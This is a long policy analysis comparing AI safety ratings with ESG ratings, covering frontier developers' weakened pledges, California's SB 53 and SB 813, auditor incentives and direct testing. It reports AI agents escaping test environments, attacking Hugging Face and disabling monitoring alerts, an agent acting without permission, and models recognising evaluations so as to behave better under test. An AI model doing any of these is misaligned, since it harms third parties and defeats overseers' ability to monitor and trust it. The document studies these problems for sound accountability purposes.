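A rater that tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of how it behaves. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models and reported that their resistance to misuse varied more than a hundredfold. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI did best, followed by Google's and then xAI's.

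That is the same order as in the institute's summer index, which is some support for its grades. But the grades show little about how large the gaps are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, and their overall scores differ by 0.27 points, yet FAR.AI found a very large gap between their models. A customer who relied on the letter grades would have thought the two about equally safe.

Two of the institute's domains allow a rough comparison of documents with outcomes. The safety frameworks grades depend on published policies, while the current harms grades depend on benchmark results, technical safeguards, incidents and military use. Across all nine companies, the two sets of grades have a rank correlation of about 0.74, but almost all of that comes from the top three, which do well on both. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.06. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework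 and each got a C− for current harms, while Meta has a reasonably detailed one and got a D−.

Six companies are too few to prove that frameworks are uninformative. The experts also based these grades partly on things that have little to do with how a model behaves, such as a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Still, nothing in the lower two-thirds of the table suggests that a better framework goes with fewer current harms.

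*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that direct tests in a newer project also found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Open-weight models did worst. This somewhat weakens Mistral's defence, because the tracker tested behaviour, and a missing policy document can't explain the result.

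Tests also have limits. One member of the institute's panel described passing the standard benchmarks as "basic functionality", and the institute treats good results as a minimum. Benchmarks don't show whether a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user's delusions over several months, or whether the developer would delay a release that its own staff thought unsafe. The second question is about the company, so a rater will almost always need documents and interviews to answer it.

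Companies can also use test results as advertising. "Safety-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", means giving a misleadingly good impression of AI safety work. The institute's report uses the term for companies that promote their product as safer than its rivals when, in one expert's view, the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Both this view and FAR.AI's apparently conflicting result can be true, because one developer may be far better than another at stopping people from misusing its model while neither knows how to keep control of a much more capable one. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

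### Weaker pledges, similar grades

Safety frameworks used to contain a fairly strong promise that the developer would stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that eight of the 12 companies with policies set conditions for halting development. This count can't show how firm each condition is.

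According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Some now make the decision depend on what competitors do. If each of the four pledged to pause only if the other three did, they could all keep their pledges without any of them pausing.

Anthropic's change got the most attention. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its pause commitment because it believes some promises make sense only if other developers match them. Anthropic argued that if it kept such promises alone, it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

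GovAI at first reacted rather negatively, but it stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. The new version also added regular reports on overall risk and a list of non-binding safety goals, and it committed Anthropic to matching competitors' safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. The earlier version was also conditional. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying in it that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

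The institute's panel severely criticised the change, and one expert said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got a B− for safety frameworks, the best grade in that domain, and its overall grade was a C+ before and after the change. The experts praised its framework for detailed definitions, a named officer in charge and outside review. Those merits may well outweigh the lost pledge, but anyone who saw only the grades would not know that the pledge was gone.

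SaferAI's method shows changes like this more clearly, because each phrase affects a particular score. Google DeepMind's framework used to say that the company's safety argument for a model "will be updated" through further testing. The next version said it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also removed a threshold that referred to AI doubling the speed of AI research, and allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on these criteria.

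It seems right to lower a company's score when it weakens its public promises, but the change doesn't always show that the company became less careful. Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer might simplify its public promises while tightening its internal rules, or might learn that an early promise was badly designed. They contrast most of these changes with Anthropic's, which came with a long public explanation. Such an explanation makes the change easier to judge, although the promise is still weaker.

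Developers also have a legal reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Investment funds face the same incentive when they describe their ESG research. Raters counter this incentive when they mark down vague language, but so far the only penalty for a low score is damage to a company's reputation.

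### Checking grades against incidents

If the grades track real safety, highly graded developers should have fewer serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 don't look encouraging. The institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. NDTV reports that the government lifted its ban on Anthropic on 30 June. FAR.AI says a leading developer, which it doesn't name, disclosed that an experimental model had escaped from its sealed environment.

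Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades. The experts based those grades on evidence up to 3 June, so they couldn't have considered later events. Comparing the grades with those events would be a poor test of the ratings even if the experts had known about them.

One reason is that the best-graded developers also make some of the most capable models. The US government issued its order because of what the models could do, and it would not have issued one to a company with a weak model, however careless. The institute grades conduct and, unlike a risk rating such as MSCI's, makes no deduction for how dangerous a company's technology is. Suppose a leading developer has a management score of 6 and an exposure of 9, while a minor one scores 3 on both. By MSCI's 2024 formula, the leader gets 7 − (9 − 6) = 4 and the minor developer gets 7 − (3 − 3) = 7. The leader behaves better but is still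 the larger risk, so it could plausibly have the larger incidents too.

The other reason is that the public usually hears about a failure inside an AI company only if the company notices it and decides to disclose it. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 10 | 30 |
| Share it notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it discloses | 90% | 25% |
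| Incidents the public hears about | 7.2 | 1.5 |

The careless developer has three times as many incidents as the careful one but appears to have about a fifth as many. An investor who penalized disclosed incidents would move money toward the careless developer and give the careful one a reason to look less closely for incidents.

On whistleblowing, some experts on the institute's panel noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against staff. The institute concluded that this doesn't demonstrate real accountability. That conclusion is sensible, because a company where nobody dares to complain would also have no reported cases.

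Incidents that come to light without the company's help are a better check. Families of users who died have sued OpenAI, and the experts counted those allegations against it in the current harms domain. They gave xAI an F in that domain, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. But a chatbot with 500 million users will probably face more lawsuits than an equally safe one with 5 million, so comparing them fairly would require data on the number of users and the types of use, which developers mostly don't disclose.

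The institute has one indicator for a company's record of serious incidents and another for how openly the company reports them, so an incident can both lower and raise a company's grades. When Alibaba Cloud had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, the experts credited the company with having "properly addressed it". Because the indicators have no fixed weights, a developer can't work out in advance whether disclosing its next incident would raise or lower its grade.

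## What the ESG record predicts for rewards tied to AI safety ratings

Little money depends on AI safety ratings yet, so nobody can measure how such rewards affect AI developers. The ESG record is the best available substitute, and it supports five testable predictions. AI developers differ from the companies that ESG raters cover, in some ways that make the predictions less likely to come true and in others that make the same problems worse.

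### Rewards that exist and rewards people have proposed

| Reward | Status | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Courts may consider a safety audit | Law in California, not yet in use | Evidence for its defence |
| Insurance that depends on an audit | Practice, on a small scale | Cover, or a lower premium |
| Minimum test results for public contracts | Proposal | Sales to governments |
| Investor screening by safety rating | Proposal | Cheaper capital |
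| Subsidies for highly rated developers | Proposal | Grants or cheap computing power |
| Immunity from lawsuits after private review | Proposal, since dropped | Freedom from paying damages |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use scores like theirs to judge their exposure to AI risks. As more AI developers go public, funds could screen them by such scores, as they already screen companies by ESG rating. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have been listed for years, but AI models are only part of their business. A fund that sold Alphabet because of Google DeepMind's C grade would also give up its stake in Google's search business. Investors could much more easily reward or punish a listed company that only developed AI.

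Insurers have a better reason than most to care about real safety, because they pay for accidents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, insures AI agents that have passed an audit against a standard it helped to create. The cover is mainly for ordinary business losses, such as refunds given away by a customer service agent. No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that safety frameworks describe, so premiums would not reflect them.

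FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments buy only models that meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard lists attacks that a model should withstand, and FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that other developers already use.

A government can also be a customer that wants fewer restrictions, so a developer can lose money by keeping a limit it considers a safety measure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

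### What California's two audit laws give a developer

The largest reward on the list was in the first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025. It would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

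Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 draft would have created "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. These standards would have been the closest thing to an official high grade, but they aren't in the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026.

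The signed text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers very little in return for an audit. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must work out how private auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, and the agency must state publicly that it endorses no AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and a court might well have considered the audit without this law.

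The companion law, AB 1405, creates no reward for developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires for its AI. The auditor must report what it found and what it could not examine. Such a report could be far more informative than an index based on public documents, but it goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. SB 813 requires the verification organisations to tell the legislature about their methods and changes in their funding, but not about their results.

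AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. In an audit the law covers, an auditor couldn't help a company write a framework and then score it, as SaferAI did with G42. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the version the governor signed only stops them from seeking a job there during the audit.

Both laws let the audited company pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes a result can hire a different auditor the next year. This matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few large developers. An auditor with four clients that pay equal amounts loses a quarter of its income when one leaves. Today's AI safety ratings mostly come from non-profits that don't depend on investors or on the companies they grade. If developers come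 to rely on paid reviews instead, they will shop around for favorable ones, as bond issuers do with credit ratings.

### Who would win

The ESG record implies that who wins a prize based on AI safety ratings will depend partly on who does the rating. One testable prediction is that when two independent raters each pick the best three of the developers they both cover, they will usually pick different sets. The prediction fails if most such pairs pick the same three between now and the end of 2028.

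Rewards tied to AI safety ratings may well depend less on the choice of rater than the ESG record predicts. A prize for the top two companies would have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI whether the payer used SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute or FAR.AI. ESG raters agree far less than that. But among the companies that both SaferAI and the institute rate, third place would have gone to Meta or Google DeepMind, depending on the rater.

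The payer's choice of rater also determines which companies can compete for the reward. G42 came third among the 12 companies SaferAI rated, but the institute doesn't rate it. Z.ai came fifth in the institute's ratings, but it has no framework, which is what SaferAI scores.

Raters can study each company closely when there are only a few. SaferAI could hardly have published its reasons for every score if it had covered 17,000 issuers. But with fewer companies, each disagreement between raters can also shift more money. If a government divides $300 million equally among 231 companies, replacing one winner moves about $1.3 million. With three AI developers, it moves $100 million, and SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind were only one percentage point apart.

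The raters broadly favour caution, outside testing and firm limits, and this shared outlook may also help explain why they currently agree. OpenAI has argued that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company compares AI safeguards to seat belt laws and better roads, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. A rater that accepted this argument might reward a broad release that another rater would penalise.

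This disagreement is deeper than most disagreements between ESG raters. People who argue about a cement maker's rating can at least agree that less carbon dioxide is better, but AI safety researchers disagree about which research directions help. Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The agreement about the top two may not last if raters with other views enter the field.

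### Documents improve faster than models

If a large reward depends on ratings, developers' published frameworks will probably improve faster than the tested safety of their models. One could check this two years after the reward begins by comparing two groups of developers, those that started below SaferAI's 2025 median of 18% and those whose models failed FAR.AI's standard. The prediction fails if the share of the second group whose models now pass is at least as large as the share of the first group that has risen above 18%.

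Scores for documents could rise very quickly. SaferAI's median scores were 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance. The best existing governance promises, combined from several companies, would earn 75%. If a company with median scores copied those promises, its overall score would rise from 18.5% to:

(16 + 17 + 21 + 75) / 4 = 32%

That nearly matches OpenAI's 33%, and the company could have reached it without running any extra tests. Some of the promises, such as appointing an independent risk officer, would cost money and probably do some good if the company kept them.

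Signs of this pattern appear even without a financial reward. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also found that some of these documents lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute calls companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to their practice.

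The main reason to doubt the prediction is that outsiders can test models directly. FAR.AI measured the cost to an attacker of finding a reusable trick, or "universal jailbreak", that gets a model to answer more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

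According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found has a known defence that some developer already uses. An AI developer can add a filter to a model much sooner than a cement maker can cut its emissions, which may take years and a new kiln. If governments paid for resistance to jailbreaks, they might get it fairly quickly. Developers could also train their models to pass the test, but FAR.AI makes that harder by keeping some of its attacks secret.

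The prediction seems more likely to hold for dangers that nobody can test well. An outsider can try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, but there is no comparable test of whether a developer could keep control of a future system much more capable than its staff. For that danger, raters have to rely mostly on the developer's written plans, which it can improve without getting any better at keeping control.

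### What happens when a rater changes its criteria

The studies of Sustainalytics and Refinitiv suggest a narrower prediction. When an AI safety rater adds a criterion that developers can meet with a document, or gives such a criterion more weight, developers will start to meet it by the next edition more often than they start to meet unchanged criteria. Outside tests of what the criterion covers will not show a similar improvement. The prediction is wrong if the test results also improve or if developers don't respond.

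There are too few AI developers to test statistically whether they respond to ratings as companies did to ESG ratings. Among companies rated by Sustainalytics, the response was roughly what one would see if one in a hundred produced a missing policy. The Future of Life Institute's summer index covers nine companies and has two indicators that the previous edition lacked, which gives 18 new combinations of company and indicator. At the Sustainalytics rate, the expected number of responses is 0.18, so most likely no company would respond. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are also hard to satisfy with a document.

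AI developers may respond much more often than that, because SaferAI gives each of them specific suggestions for raising its score on every criterion. The institute's index is harder to optimize for because its experts choose their own weights.

Researchers can also look at individual documents instead of averages. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If three developers add the same paragraph in the month after a rater starts to reward it, anyone will be able to see the additions, whereas ESG researchers had to infer such responses from monthly scores.

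### Small rewards and large ones

If AI safety ratings follow the ESG pattern, most developers that take a small reward, meaning one worth less than the cost of the extra safety work it requires, will have met its conditions already, so the reward will mostly add labels to existing practices. A large reward will lead more developers to change something, but their documents will improve more than their test results. These predictions are wrong if a small reward persuades careless developers to improve, or if a large one raises test results at least as much as documents.

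A loan discount would be small for a leading developer. If a company borrowed $10 billion to build data centres and its interest rate fell by 5 basis points, the largest discount in Crown's contract, it would save:

$10 billion × 0.0005 = $5 million a year

A company seems unlikely to delay an important model by three months for that discount, but it might accept the discount for things it was doing anyway, as borrowers with transparent sustainability-linked loans seem to have done.

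SB 813 will provide a natural test of small rewards, because an audit that may not persuade a court is worth little to a developer. If the prediction is right, the first developers to hire verification organisations will be those that already get the best grades. If xAI or Mistral went first and fixed its weaknesses to pass, that would cast doubt on the prediction.

Immunity from lawsuits would have been a large reward, but a flawed one, because it is worth more to a company that expects to cause more harm. The figures below are invented.

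| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages per year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Most it would pay for immunity | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected damages with immunity | $0 | $0 |

The careless developer would pay ten times as much for a certificate as a careful one, and could spend the money on consultants, polished documents and the most lenient reviewer it could find. Once certified, it would be immune, so becoming more careful would save it nothing in damages. If reviewers could reliably recognise carelessness, the developer would have to become careful to get the certificate. Immunity therefore makes sense only if reviewers are very good at telling real effort from effort spent on presentation, and ESG raters often were not.

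### What developers will stop saying

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage that risk or whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The ESG record suggests that companies will respond to rewards tied to safety ratings by making fewer promises that an outsider could check, such as a fixed interval between tests. By the end of 2028, large developers' frameworks will contain fewer of these promises than their 2025 versions did, even though they will cover more topics.

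Developers have less freedom to stay silent about safety than investment funds had about ESG. SB 53 lists ten matters that a framework must address, including how the developer responds to serious incidents and protects its models from theft. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for each new model. It can word these disclosures vaguely, but it can't legally drop the subject the way a fund can delete "ESG" from a brochure.

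A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that liability for false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, where they don't have to discuss it. The good-faith exception should reduce that worry for honest companies. But a cautious lawyer may still advise a chief executive to say nothing, since even a weak case takes time and money to defend.

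Incident disclosure is a more serious concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers are likely to conclude that an open report may later be cited in a complaint against them.

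The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A loss of control counts only if it leads to injury or major property damage, although a separate category covers models that deliberately evade safeguards.

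That limit leaves out many near misses. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An investor who knew only of the public incidents would have badly underestimated that number.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports some contrary evidence, which is that OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed. A company whose failures are already public may prefer strict rules that also bind its competitors. That is a reason to support disclosure rules for everyone, but it doesn't show that a company will volunteer more about itself.

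### Whether enforcement would carry over

Regulators won ESG cases mostly by comparing a company's statements with its records, and the same method can work for AI. In two US cases from 2024, investigators could check a company's claims about AI against its product. The SEC fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that it did not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, brought a case against Evolv, a maker of security scanners, over claims about how well its AI detected weapons.

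A claim that a model is "safe" is too vague to check, but a claim that staff constantly watch every test run can be compared with logs and staff rotas. California's complaint against OpenAI is partly about a claim that can be checked this way. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

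No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can be based on violations of other laws, so the case may still involve SB 53. But the state's first big case over AI safety claims relies at least partly on older, broader laws that would exist without any rule on safety frameworks.

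Others have accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 itself. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for dangers such as loss of control and had not done so. Such a breach should be easy to establish, because the promise is public and the document either exists or doesn't, but a developer can avoid another one by not making the promise next time.

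Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing the law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could cost the company more, because the state seeks the profits from the practices it is suing over.

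Enforcement has so far come late. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attorney general then opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, but the companies write these summaries themselves, so they can't replace inspections.

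The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. An industry-wide investigation could help where single cases can't, because the agency can demand comparable records from several companies before an accident draws attention to one. But it may end without any charges, and because the FTC is looking for deception, it will learn more about what developers claimed than about which of them is safest.

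California's lawsuit improves on the ESG cases in one respect, because it targets the developer, whose statements and records safety raters rely on. In the ESG cases, regulators mostly fined funds that had bought shares in companies that described themselves flatteringly. If developers expect more such lawsuits, the information they give raters should become more accurate, even if they provide less of it.

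### Ratings that nobody can check in time

Credit raters can count defaults, and ESG raters could at least count fines and injuries. The harms that AI safety ratings mainly try to prevent are rare and extreme, so there may be nothing to count until it is too late. An invented example shows how little even a catastrophe would reveal about a rater. Take nine developers, of which four have good grades and a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and five have bad grades and a 3% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is:

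4 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19 a year, or about one every five years

The first catastrophe would have a 79% chance (0.15/0.19) of coming from a badly graded developer. If the grades meant nothing and all nine developers were equally dangerous, the chance would still be 56% (5/9). So even after five years and a catastrophe, the public would have only slightly more reason to trust the rater than before.

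This is a strong argument for judging ratings by smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments. But data on those failures depend on developers disclosing them, and the developers that look hardest for failures will report the most.

AI ratings also go out of date much faster than ESG ratings. A factory changes slowly, so last year's emissions are a fair guide to this year's. FAR.AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by mid-September the Midas Project was complaining about the company's newer releases. A bank that fixed a developer's interest rate for a year based on the July test would soon have been rewarding the developer for a model it had replaced. A safety framework lasts longer than a model and is therefore more convenient for a contract, which could lead payers to rely on documents even though better evidence exists.

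### The case for ratings despite their faults

Without ratings, customers and officials would have to compare developers mostly by the companies' own announcements. Even a flawed outside rating can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A developer competing for scarce researchers, some of whom worry about catastrophic risk, may care more about a bad rating than about a $5 million discount.

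Comparisons also make it harder for a developer to claim that appointing a risk officer or publishing numerical thresholds is impractical when a rival has already done it.

Ratings also give the public a baseline for comparison. The Future of Life Institute kept its indicators largely the same between its winter and summer editions, so readers can see where a company improved or slipped. Its old, dated editions remain available, whereas Refinitiv's customers found that it had rewritten past scores. Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for their scores, so a critic can dispute one score without rejecting the whole system.

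Raters can also warn people when a pledge weakens. A researcher who scores every sentence of a framework notices when "will" becomes "may", which few investors would. The institute was similarly useful in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause AI development. It pointed out that both companies made any slowdown or pause conditional on several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that outsiders could verify, and that neither promised to go first. Someone who saw only the headlines might have taken the statements as a new commitment.

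Publishing the ratings produces all of these benefits without anyone tying payments to them. Large payments could reduce the benefits. When a grade is worth $100 million, developers have more reason to write their frameworks for the rater, and the public then learns less from the frameworks about what the company intends to do. But four leading developers weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause while raters were publicly grading them, so reputation alone is evidently not enough to make a company keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive.

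## Ways to pay for tested safety instead of good paperwork

Reputation alone doesn't make developers keep expensive promises, so some governments and investors will want to add financial incentives. They can avoid several of ESG investors' mistakes, though each remedy fixes only part of the problem. The remedy with the best evidence addresses auditors who are lenient with the companies that pay them.

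### Auditors the client can't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator on 473 of these plants in 2009 and 2010.

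About half the plants stayed under the old system, which worked very badly. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers measured the same plants and found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

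For the other plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

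Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one. This suggests the reforms changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison plants six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

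Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, since honest audits changed a plant's conduct only when it had reason to fear the result. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

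The experiment was too small to show which of the four changes mattered most, though reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonus began. It also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

California's new audit laws let an AI developer choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. A state agency could instead collect fees from all developers, assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier for an AI model than for a chimney's emissions, because a saved copy of the model stays the same between visits. But there are few developers and few qualified auditors, so an auditor may expect to audit the same developer again. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's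 systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work.

Gujarat's auditors had an agreed quantity to measure. An honest auditor with a checklist of safety policies will truthfully report that the policies exist.

### What crash tests add

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit funded by insurers, rates cars by crashing them into barriers, so a carmaker can't raise its score by publishing a safety policy. The institute has also compared its ratings with deaths on the road. It found that drivers of cars with the top rating in an older frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating.

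Carmakers do adapt to the tests. In 2012, the institute added a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Just two of the first 11 models earned the top rating. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, and scores improved. In 2016, the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating. The institute soon began rating the passenger's side too.

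The manufacturers had designed their cars to do well on the test, but they had also made drivers safer. A company that copies a rival's ethics policy to please an ESG rater may have protected nobody. The main advantage of direct tests is that they can produce some real improvement even when companies game them.

AI testers can reduce gaming by changing their attacks every year and keeping some secret, as FAR.AI does. They also need money and access that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. Car insurers fund crash tests because they cover the cost of crashes, but AI insurance is still too small to support much testing. Developers can change a model overnight, so testers should use the version customers get and repeat the test after major updates.

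### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, software can behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Leading models have become much more capable since, so the 83% figure probably understates what they can do now.

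Test recognition matters because it changes how models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's work with OpenAI demonstrated that models act differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, says Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and reportedly warned that test recognition could weaken the evidence from alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends.

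An invented example shows the danger for anyone who pays for test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate of misbehaviour is:

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

If the next version recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 0.2%, a fivefold improvement, even though customers see as much misbehaviour as before.

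This problem is less serious for tests of resistance to misuse. A tester who tries to trick a model into explaining how to make a poison does what a criminal would do, so a model that refuses anything resembling such a test will also refuse many criminals. The problem is worse for tests of what a model does without being asked when it detects no monitoring.

For those tests, evaluators can look for misbehaviour in records of real use or study whether training rewarded it. Both require access to the developer's systems. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, including when governments buy AI for high-stakes uses.

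### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Liability for false statements can't be enforced when nobody outside a company would learn that its claims were false. Embedded evaluators could check those claims.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit,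 is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

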